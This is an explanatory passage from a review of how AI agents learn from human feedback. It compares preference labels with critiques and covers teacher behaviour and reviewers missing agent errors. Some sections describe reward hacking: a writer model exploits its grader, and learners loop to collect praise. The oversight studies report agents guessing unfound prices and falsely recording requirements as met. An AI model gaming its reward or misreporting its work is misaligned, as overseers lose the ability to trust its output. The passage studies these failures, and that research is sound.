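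More comparisons can help if the agent sometimes combines the aisle seat with a Saturday flight, because the seat's credit will then average out. But a Saturday flight usually comes with a hotel booking that starts on Saturday, so comparisons between such runs can't separate the effect of the flight date from that of the hotel date. The reward model may learn to favour hotel stays that start on a Friday, which would be wrong for a traveller who arrives on a Saturday.

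People usually resolve this kind of ambiguity with common sense. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she chose it for its small classes rather than its place in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model, however, treats both explanations as equally plausible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested two remedies with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. In one remedy, a language model proposed ten considerations that might matter, such as a film's humour or emotional depth, and the preference model could use only those. This model's accuracy in predicting people's other choices was 8.1 percentage points higher for dilemmas, and 6.8 points higher for films, than that of a model limited to ten random dimensions.

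The other remedy was to show some participants three statements after each choice about what it seemed to imply, and let them keep or remove each one. This added 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not help for films (−0.7). Letting people adjust the statements on a five-level scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Background knowledge therefore helped more than the participants' comments, which were most useful when the model had seen only a few choices.

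### Counting the information

A critique such as "Step 7 was wrong" identifies the faulty step, so the learner doesn't have to work out which step to blame (the credit assignment problem). This information can be measured in bits. A message that picks out one of N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits, so one bit halves the number of possibilities.

Assume that the booking run has twelve steps with eight options at each, that exactly one step is wrong, and that the learner knows this. Every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, and each of the seven options the agent didn't take there is equally likely to be right. The person makes no mistakes and the learner understands her perfectly. Then:

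| Feedback | What it picks out | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | One of two runs | At most log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Critique naming the faulty step | One of 12 steps | At most log₂ 12 = 3.6 bits |
| Correction naming the right option as well | One of the 7 other options at that step | At most log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits more |

The critique "At step 7 you should have chosen Friday the 12th" carries up to 6.4 bits, enough to pick one repair out of 12 × 7 = 84. Picking it with preference labels would take at least seven comparisons, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64 possibilities. Seven would be enough only if the learner could construct pairs of runs that split the remaining possibilities almost evenly each time. An agent that compares whatever runs it happens to produce will usually need more.

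Feedback carries less information when the learner could have predicted it. If the reward model already gives run A a 73% chance of winning, the label carries 0.84 bits on average, and at 99% it carries 0.08. Similarly, naming step 7 adds little if nearly all the agent's mistakes happen at the fare calendar. The table also leaves out the reason behind a critique, which can help the agent on later trips regardless of this run's length.

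*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people are more likely to choose options with a higher reward. A comparison offers two options, and for simple reward functions it cuts the space of possible rewards in half. Someone who corrects a robot's movement is choosing from all the changes they could have made, and someone who points to the responsible part of a run is choosing from all its parts. However, the learner usually has to guess what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead it to the wrong conclusion about the reward.

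### When a critique is wrong or misread

Suppose a reviewer names the right step 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other eleven at random. Her critique then carries 2.2 bits instead of 3.6. If she is right only half the time, it carries 0.9 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit in a perfectly reliable preference label. A preference label that is right 80% of the time carries only 0.28 bits. Which kind of feedback is more informative therefore depends partly on how much harder it is to find an error than to recognise the better result.

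The learner gets these amounts of information only if it has an accurate estimate of how reliable the reviewer is. If it treats every critique as correct, a mistaken critique is worse than no critique. For example, a reviewer who notices that the hotel booking starts on Saturday might blame step 9, where the agent chose the hotel. The agent would then learn to book hotels from the day before the flight arrives, and it would keep making the real mistake, which was choosing the cheapest flight.

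A correct comment can also mislead the learner if the system misreads it. In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' grid experiment, the language model's marks were wrong nearly 30% of the time even after people received instructions.

A learner that translates text can misread feedback if it makes wrong assumptions about what a reviewer could have said. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten German speakers, most of them translation students, to review machine translations of English talks by marking the wrong words in some sentences and correcting others. Marking gave them no way to indicate a missing word, so an unmarked sentence could still be incomplete. When correcting, they often rewrote translations that were already adequate. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, so a learner that treated every changed word as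 an error would greatly overestimate how many mistakes it had made.

The experiment also tested whether knowing which words were wrong helped. Training on either kind of feedback raised the system's score on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a human translation, from 23.9 to 24.6. Kreutzer and colleagues then discarded the locations of the errors and gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words that people had marked or corrected. With this change, the two kinds of feedback gave scores of 24.5 and 24.6, so this training method gained almost nothing from the locations.

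### What happens when agents train on each kind

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six kinds of feedback on ten control tasks, in which agents learned to walk, swim, move an object or drive in traffic. A program generated all the feedback from the tasks' true rewards and from expert agents. The kinds were:

- ratings from 1 to 10 of a stretch of behaviour
- comparisons of two stretches
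- demonstrations
- corrections, in which an expert agent improved on a stretch
- descriptions, which gave an average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

Each reward model learned from about 10,000 pieces of feedback, and a new agent then trained on the model's predictions. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, except on the swimming task, where demonstrations did.

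The researchers then added random errors. Reward models trained on ratings or comparisons moved further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions. Moderate errors sometimes even improved the agents that learned from corrections, perhaps because nearly identical pairs had less influence on the reward model.

Each description covered a single kind of situation and action, while a rating or comparison covered up to 50 steps. The results therefore fit the idea that credit assignment is a large part of the difficulty. But the simulation also supplied information that people would struggle to give, since few could state the average reward for a cluster of robot poses. The corrections didn't identify which step was wrong. The reward model learned only that the corrected stretch was better than the original, so it faced the same credit assignment problem as with any other comparison.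 The simulation also produced all six kinds of feedback in equal numbers, regardless of how long a person would need to provide each one.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage for detailed feedback in a test with human reviewers. The reviewers read two long answers from a language model with 8 billion parameters, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons, and chose the better answer. The model then rewrote its answers, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each version and the one before it formed a new preference pair that differed in only one respect, which left little doubt about why one was preferred.

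Human judges gave the model trained on these pairs an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on the reviewers' choices between the two original answers. On the usual scale, the first model would be expected to win about 73% of comparisons. The judges used only 40 test questions, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

Isolating each change seems to have contributed little. When CH-Wang and colleagues paired the original answer with the final version, which combined all the fixes, the rating was 1612, not significantly lower than with isolated changes. Most of the benefit probably came from giving the model a deliberately improved answer to learn from, instead of the better of two ordinary ones.

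### Keeping the words and keeping only the score

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested what written feedback adds to a numerical score on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment of an AI safety research project. A stronger model stood in for a human expert (Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans). For each output, it wrote a detailed assessment and then a score from 0 to 100.

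A real expert couldn't assess every output during training, so a copy of the small model acted as the grader. Training went in rounds:

1. The expert assesses a sample of the writer's latest outputs.
2. The grader learns from these assessments.
3. The writer trains by reinforcement learning on the grader's scores.
4. After a while the expert assesses new outputs, and the process repeats.

The repetition is needed because of *over-optimization*, in which training against an imperfect reward keeps raising the score while real quality falls. The writer finds outputs that the grader overrates, and new assessments of those outputs can correct the grader.

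Ye and Benton measured success by the share of the *performance gap* that each method recovered:

(expert's score after training − score before) / (best achievable score − score before)

To find the best achievable score, the expert graded everything, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so a method that gained 31 points on stories would have achieved about 80% of the possible gain.

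| How the grader learned | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert assessments, only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Detailed grading criteria based on the expert's assessments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Training on the full written assessments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

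Better grading criteria helped with stories in the first round, but revising them in later rounds added little. For plans, the criteria did no better than the original instructions. Training the grader worked much better, but it required thousands of assessments at the start. When trained on only a few, the grader agreed with the expert less than it had before training.

In another test on stories, Ye and Benton discarded the written assessments and trained the grader to predict only the scores. This grader had as much data as the most successful version, but the writer began over-optimizing against it within 200 training steps in every round. New scores corrected the grader each time, but the writer soon learned new ways to exploit it. The grader trained on full assessments resisted over-optimization for much longer.

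In the reverse experiment, a grader that learned from the expert's written comments without seeing the scores recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as a grader that saw both.

Part of the difference may arise because the grader trained on full assessments wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the score-only grader gave a number directly. Writing out its reasoning might make a grader harder to exploit even if it learned nothing from the expert's words. The experiment also compared critiques with scores rather than with preference labels.

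The benefit of repeated feedback was clearer. When Ye and Benton trained a new writer from scratch, it recovered the whole gap with graders from the second and third rounds, but not with the grader from the first round, which had seen only an untrained writer's work. DAgger is based on the same reasoning.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data varied noticeably. That variation could explain the gap between 35% and 39% for plans, but the gap between 8% and 80% for stories is much too large. Human experts might also be less consistent than the model that replaced them, although the model's scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points out of 100.

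### The case for preference labels

To write a useful critique, a person has to know what is wrong and put it into words, but they can choose the better of two outputs without doing either. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. They used about an hour of human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward.

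Experts may also know more than they can spell out. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers either chose between two documents or scored them one at a time against criteria written by other legal experts. The lawyers favoured the higher-quality document 67% of the time when choosing and 54% when scoring. After the researchers combined the lawyers' judgements on each task, the ranking from choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from scores.

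Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers recognise qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgement that are hard to list in advance. But the better documents were also longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which document was longer and estimated that about two thirds of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis tends to be long. A lawyer writing a critique could also mention whatever a fixed list of criteria had left out.

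The reasons people give for a choice may have little to do with why they made it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. A system trained on those explanations would learn reasons that played no part in the decision. The choices weren't very dependable either, since they matched the existing labels for the same data only 56% of the time.

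A choice between two runs also shows how much different faults matter. Suppose one run books the right flight and a hotel an hour from the conference, and another books the wrong flight and a hotel next door to it. A reviewer can list both faults without saying which is worse, but a preference between the runs shows which one the reviewer considers worse. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which can't estimate how much each rewrite improves an answer.

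Finally, choices need no interpretation and are easy to combine. If seven out of ten people prefer the Friday run, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of log(7/3) = 0.85. Ten written critiques might point to ten different passages, and someone would have to decide which of them agree. CH-Wang and colleagues' reviewers agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. Reviewers who marked different passages may not have disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark everything.

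Combining many labels cancels random mistakes but not mistakes that people share. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing labels on the clearest choices left most of the reward signal intact, while reversing labels on the closest choices almost destroyed it. People are also most likely to mislabel close choices.

### How long each kind takes

People can often choose between items faster than they can score them, but the time saved depends on the material. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing paintings took 60% less time per item than rating them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing than at rating, because comparing required them to read about twice as much text.

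| What people judged | Time for a choice | Time for other feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips of one or two seconds (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 seconds | Not measured |
| Paintings (*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*) | 10.7 seconds | 27.3 seconds for a rating |
| Legal documents (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes for a score against a list of criteria |
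| Two long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 7.0 minutes | 7.6 minutes for marked passages, reasons and a choice |

Only the last row directly compares choices with critiques. Marking passages and giving reasons took only 9% longer than choosing, probably because the reviewers had to read both answers carefully anyway. Corrections took more time. Kreutzer and colleagues' participants took about five times as long to correct a sentence as to mark its errors, and Chen and colleagues' annotators needed 27 minutes for each short program.

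A person comparing clips that last a second or two could make hundreds of choices in those 27 minutes. Reviewing a long agent run is more like reviewing the long answers, since most of the work is reading. A reviewer has to follow 24 steps to choose between two twelve-step bookings, but only 12 to critique one.

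## How do people behave when they teach an agent?

People who teach an agent by marking its actions vary in how well they do it, as Judah and colleagues' users did, and they judge the same action differently as the agent improves. They also praise more than they punish, mark some actions before the agent takes them and others too late, and often give no mark at all. Methods that learn from marks assume that the teacher watches each action, judges it on its merits and presses the matching key. An algorithm that ignores how people actually teach will learn things they didn't mean to teach.

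### Encouragement and hints

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen to see how untrained people teach. Eighteen people had to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Even this small kitchen has about 10,000 possible situations. People could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, but they couldn't tell Sophie what to do. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The learning algorithm ignored these clicks, which only showed the researchers what people meant. All but one of the 18 taught Sophie the task.

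The instructions described the rewards as feedback, so a reward attached to an object should have been about the object Sophie had just used. For eight people, fewer than half of these rewards were. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. This makes sense only as a hint to pick it up, so they were using a channel designed for critique to give advice.

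Ordinary reinforcement learning credits such a reward to the agent's last action. Suppose the booking agent has just selected the Saturday fare by mistake and its cursor starts moving towards Friday. If a person presses "good" to encourage the change, the algorithm rewards the selection of Saturday instead.

To fix this, the researchers added a separate channel for hints. People could right-click an object to tell the agent to use it next, and the algorithm then tried to choose an action involving that object. In another paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) ran a second user study with a version of Sophie that accepted guidance. They reported significant improvements on several measures of learning.

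People in the first study also praised much more than they punished, and on average 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing most things wrong, so good performance can't explain it. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to motivate Sophie, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or punishment may have seemed useless because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it.

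Excess praise can create the loops that trap an agent trained to maximise its marks. It also misleads an algorithm that treats marks as evidence, since a "good" meant as encouragement counts in favour of whatever the agent just did. Thomaz and Breazeal later added a button just for encouragement. Cederborg and colleagues report that people then used the ordinary reward less to encourage the agent, and that the agent performed better. Thomaz and colleagues also planned an "undo" response to show people that punishment works. After a punishment, Sophie would reverse its last action, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up.

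People gave more feedback as the session went on, although the researchers had expected them to give less. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action overall, and by the third quarter many were giving about one for every action. In interviews, they said they had realized that their feedback was helping, even when Sophie didn't respond at once. Many also tried attaching rewards to objects and stopped when it made no difference. People were therefore adapting to the learner, but the timing was unhelpful because this kind of algorithm learns more from early rewards than from later ones. Thomaz and colleagues proposed that Sophie should look back and forth between objects when it was unsure, so that people would know when to help.

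### Evaluating and advising

Bignold and colleagues compared people who judge an agent's actions with people who tell it what to do. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each helped an agent through one attempt at Mountain Car, in which a car must rock its way out of a valley. All of them first heard how to solve the task. Ten could approve or disapprove of the agent's last action, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten could tell the agent to accelerate left or right, and it did. Everyone had half a second to press a key at each step, but could adjust this time and stop whenever they liked.

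The advisers were almost twice as accurate as the evaluators, measured against the known best action in each situation. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the evaluators can't have been right much more than half the time. An algorithm such as Policy Shaping would learn almost nothing from feedback that unreliable.

Bignold and colleagues think the main cause was delay. If a person says "left" one step late, the advice is usually still correct, because the car should keep accelerating the same way until it stops and rolls back. The advisers' errors were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. But an untrained car chooses its actions almost at random, so a "bad" that arrives one step late is often applied to a different action, which may have been good.

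If this explanation is right, much of the gap comes from the time limit rather than from people's judgement. TAMER corrects for such delays, but the agent in this experiment didn't. In Cederborg and colleagues' study, the game paused after every move to give people time to judge it. A person reviewing the record of a finished booking has no time limit.

The advisers also stepped in on more than twice as many steps as the evaluators (p = 0.037) and on almost twice the share of available steps (p = 0.11). These results are weaker than the one for accuracy. Across both groups, people gave input on only about nine steps on average. The researchers also counted p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, instead of the usual 0.05. That cutoff is exactly the p-value of the weakest difference they call significant, which is that the advisers gave higher ratings for how well they felt the agent followed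 their advice. Krening and Feigh's participants likewise found advising less frustrating than critiquing. Bignold and colleagues' two groups were about equally content with how much time they had spent.

Like Sophie's teachers, the evaluators were biased toward approval. On average, 66% of their marks were positive, and no evaluator gave more disapproval than approval.

### What silence means

When a teacher gives no feedback on an action, she may approve of it, disapprove of it, or not be paying attention. The right interpretation depends on her habits. Suppose right and wrong actions are equally likely, and a teacher comments on 90% of wrong actions but only 50% of right ones. She is five times as likely to be silent after a right action as after a wrong one (50% versus 10%), so her silence raises the probability that the action was right from 50% to 83%. If she instead praises 90% of right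 actions and criticizes only 50% of wrong ones, her silence lowers the probability to 17%. If she is silent only because her attention wanders, the probability stays at 50%.

Cederborg and colleagues tested different interpretations of silence with their 26 volunteers, who were silent 30% of the time. The volunteers first marked videos of Pac-Man games without any instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as disapproval. Everyone marked the same games again, with the videos flipped left to right so that they looked new. An agent then trained on each set of marks.

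| Instruction about silence | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |
| No human marks | 426 | 354 |

Neither instruction helped, and telling people that silence meant approval made their marks much less useful. They may have left more good actions unmarked, which would give less information to a learner that ignores silence.

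Changing the algorithm worked better than changing the instructions. When Cederborg and colleagues treated each silence as approval, the agents improved on both boards. This interpretation worked better even when people had been told that silence would mean disapproval.

People may naturally use silence to mean "fine", but a simpler explanation is that most of the actions in the videos were reasonable, since the experimenters had won some of the games. In a separate test, an agent did better when the researchers marked every action in the videos as good than when they marked them all as bad. Silence could mean something quite different when the agent is a beginner that gets most things wrong.

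Treating silence as approval is also risky when people miss errors. At the 70% reliability that Cederborg and colleagues assumed, a reviewer who overlooks the Saturday fare and says nothing would raise the agent's estimate that the fare was the right choice from 50% to 70%. They suggest that a learner could work out what silence means for each teacher, but they didn't test this. Asking people for a verdict every time isn't a good alternative, since Bignold and colleagues describe earlier research in which a stream of questions from the learner caused some teachers to "turn their brain off".

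### Praise as a message

People tend to use rewards to tell an agent that an action was right, even when a learner that only maximizes reward could keep collecting them by going in circles. Ho and colleagues tested several other explanations for this behaviour.

In the first experiment, 35 of the 39 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response at all, so most people seem to expect a dog to put up with a scolding for the sake of later praise. The response scale mixed physical treats and shocks with spoken praise and scolding, which might have confused people, so the researchers gave 40 people a purely physical scale and another 40 a purely verbal one. Still, 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second created a loop that a dog could exploit.

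People reduce their rewards as an agent learns a task, but they do so slowly and don't stop once it knows what to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained a dog that appeared to improve over several days and then, on the last day, walked in a circle. For 24 of the 37, the circle still earned more reward than punishment. In a longer version, the dog first performed perfectly for seven days, and the average net reward for the circle was no longer clearly above zero, though people were still praising the correct steps at the end.

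The most direct test involved dogs and children, all of them simulated, that really learned from the feedback. In three experiments with 180 people each, some learners tried to maximise their total reward. Others treated each reward as a clue to what the teacher wanted. A learner of the second kind considers every possible plan, meaning a choice of one move for each square outside the house. In this small garden there are 2,592 of them. After each response it updates the probability of every plan by Bayes' rule:

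P(plan | feedback) ∝ P(plan) × P(feedback₁ | plan) × P(feedback₂ | plan) × …

Praise is likely if the move fits the plan and unlikely if it doesn't, so each response favours some plans over others.

People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they were much less successful at getting the reward maximisers to complete the whole route. These learners walked back and forth collecting praise, yet their teachers praised them no less than the other learners' teachers did. In the first of the three experiments, people gave slightly more praise to the maximisers that could plan ahead, which were also harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error.

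A simulated teacher could train every learner on this task by giving a large reward for entering the house and mild punishments for stepping into the garden or walking backwards, but people didn't teach that way. It is therefore easier to change the algorithm than the teacher, although even a learner that treats praise as a message has to know what the praise refers to. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly praised moves in the right direction, while 16 praised any step onto the path, including steps back towards the start.

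People seem to interpret punishment from other people in the same way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a painful one.

The wording of spoken or written feedback helps show what it refers to. "Good job" refers to something the agent has done, while "You should have gone to the living room" refers to an action it didn't take. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* describes a learner that works out what a comment refers to, then uses the comment's positive or negative tone to estimate the reward. One version relied only on what the person explicitly said, and another also made assumptions about how people normally communicate. Both learned from people in a live test, as did a neural network trained on conversations between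 humans.

### What people tell language models

Volunteers in an experiment have agreed to give feedback, but people who use a chatbot are trying to get something done. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. The feedback people did give was often vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". A system that learns from such users gets feedback far less often than the Pac-Man agent did.

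Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users to find out why people who give good feedback to coworkers don't give it to chatbots. They identified four barriers, which involve common ground, verifying answers, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with six features meant to lower these barriers. Twenty people tried both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and gave better and more frequent feedback with the new interface. The study is small, but it supports the lesson of Sophie's Kitchen that the quality of feedback depends partly on the channel people use to give it.

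The feedback users do give can be valuable. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports consistently better results with users' comments than without them. GPT-OSS's result, for example, rose from 48.5% to 54.7%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), however, describes such feedback as revealing about users but noisy as a learning signal.

With agents that use tools, people mostly complain that the agent has lost track of something. *PersonaForge* sorted users' corrections by what they were about:

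| Complaint | Number of corrections |
|---|---|
| Lost context | About 7,000 |
| Wrong approach | About 2,100 |
| Wrong format | About 1,900 |
| Ignored instruction | 714 |
| Made-up information | 316 |

Lost context accounts for nearly 60% of these corrections and made-up information for less than 3%. Users can easily tell when an agent has forgotten something they said, because they remember saying it. But they can object to an invented fact only if they know or suspect that it is false. The low percentage may therefore mean that agents seldom make things up, or that users seldom notice.

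## Which errors do people catch, and which do they miss?

To write a full critique of the Vienna booking, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, trace the error to step 7, and know that the agent should have picked the 12th. A low score requires only the first ability, a critique that identifies the faulty step requires the first two, and a correction requires all three. People often have one ability without the next. For example, a traveller who lands in Vienna after the conference has opened knows that something went wrong but may not know which of the twelve steps caused it.

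### Errors that set off no warning

The wrong date at step 7 is a *silent defect*, an error that causes no visible failure, so only deliberate checking reveals it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people find such defects in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each used the agent to write six short functions. The participants did not know that the researchers had decided in advance what the agent would produce: two correct functions, two with a visible defect and two with a silent one.

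Each function came with automatic checks that people had to pass before handing in the work. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. A visible defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem, whereas a silent defect passed the checks.

People easily found the visible defects, but they fixed only 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), the person rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones, so a training system could not use these ratings to filter out mistaken approvals.

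Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person's checking got. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| How far the review got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code violated | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
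| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

People usually fixed a defect once they recognised it. They recognised the defect in 30 cases after a test or inspection had exposed it, and they fixed 26 of those. They fixed two others by another route. Most misses happened earlier, because the person never produced any evidence that something was wrong.

To produce that evidence, a reviewer usually needs some idea of what might be wrong. In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' bills, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge reveals this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund does, because the balance should be zero but isn't.

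Nine of the 12 people who received the refund defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect in a function that was supposed to merge overlapping class times. The agent had written `<=` where it needed `<`, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single class from 9 to 11. Because fix rates varied this much, the overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

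The improvement in the second round came from better checks. People went beyond the required checks about 91% of the time in both rounds, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them which of their first three solutions were wrong, and one participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" as a result. Practice may have helped too. Reviewers at work seldom learn what they have missed, so the first round is probably closer to ordinary conditions.

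Even the first-round results may overstate how well people catch errors, because four of the agent's six functions were wrong, and people have less reason to suspect an agent that usually succeeds. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described checking a system's work at first and then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

### Skill, time and recent failures

Better programmers found more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the beginners' 17% was two defects. Experience delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference.

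People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who found a defect also had to fix it and test the code again, so the longer times don't prove that slower reviewing catches more. The share of time people spent not typing is more suggestive. It was 62% on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it, which fits with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs of a successful review.

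People had some sense of when they had been careful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking for the one they fixed 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may make people feel they were thorough.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. Fading alertness also can't fully explain the low rate, because the six did much worse than people who met the silent defect before the visible one, who fixed 39%.

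### Why a reasonable process misleads reviewers

Web-browsing tasks are often less clear-cut than coding tasks, which have right answers that a test can reveal, and the record of the agent's work is longer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that displays its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

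In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they wanted. The final results, after any help from the person, were often wrong:

| Task | Wrong results | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The agent's log listed three items, but the cart contained two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section |
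| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the youth price when it couldn't find it |

In the aquarium task, people sometimes noticed an error but did not manage to fix it. The agent guessed the price in six runs. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people became aware of this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

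Some people noticed a warning sign and ignored it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted the agent anyway. Another counted five tuna recipes out of six and considered that good enough. A reviewer who doesn't mention an error may therefore have noticed it and decided it didn't matter.

In the second study, people looked at finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers had prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a *specification* listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

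Half of the participants explained at least one mistaken approval by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. The Vienna booking shows why a reasonable process is weak evidence that the result is correct. An outline of the run would read "find the conference address, compare fares, choose a flight, book a hotel, pay", which is how a sensible person would book the trip. But the agent chose the wrong date during one of those steps, and the outline omits the date. A specification would include "the flight leaves on Friday 12 March", which a reviewer can compare with the ticket.

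Experienced programmers use similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which developers treated a coding agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Reviewers still wanted to see the process. They went back to the agent's full record more often with the specification than with the other summaries, and they took the longest with it. Some found the list of requirements too disconnected from what the agent had done. So for the third study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the full record. Twelve new people each judged four runs with this display and four with a version of the original, and half of the answers they judged were wrong.

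| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. Going by the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The entire gain came from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display. Reviewers were faster and more confident with the new display, but they caught no more errors. With so few people, even the time saving could be due to chance.

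The display's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent was mistaken. An AI critic, by contrast, is supposed to challenge the agent's claims. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

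### Planted errors in research papers

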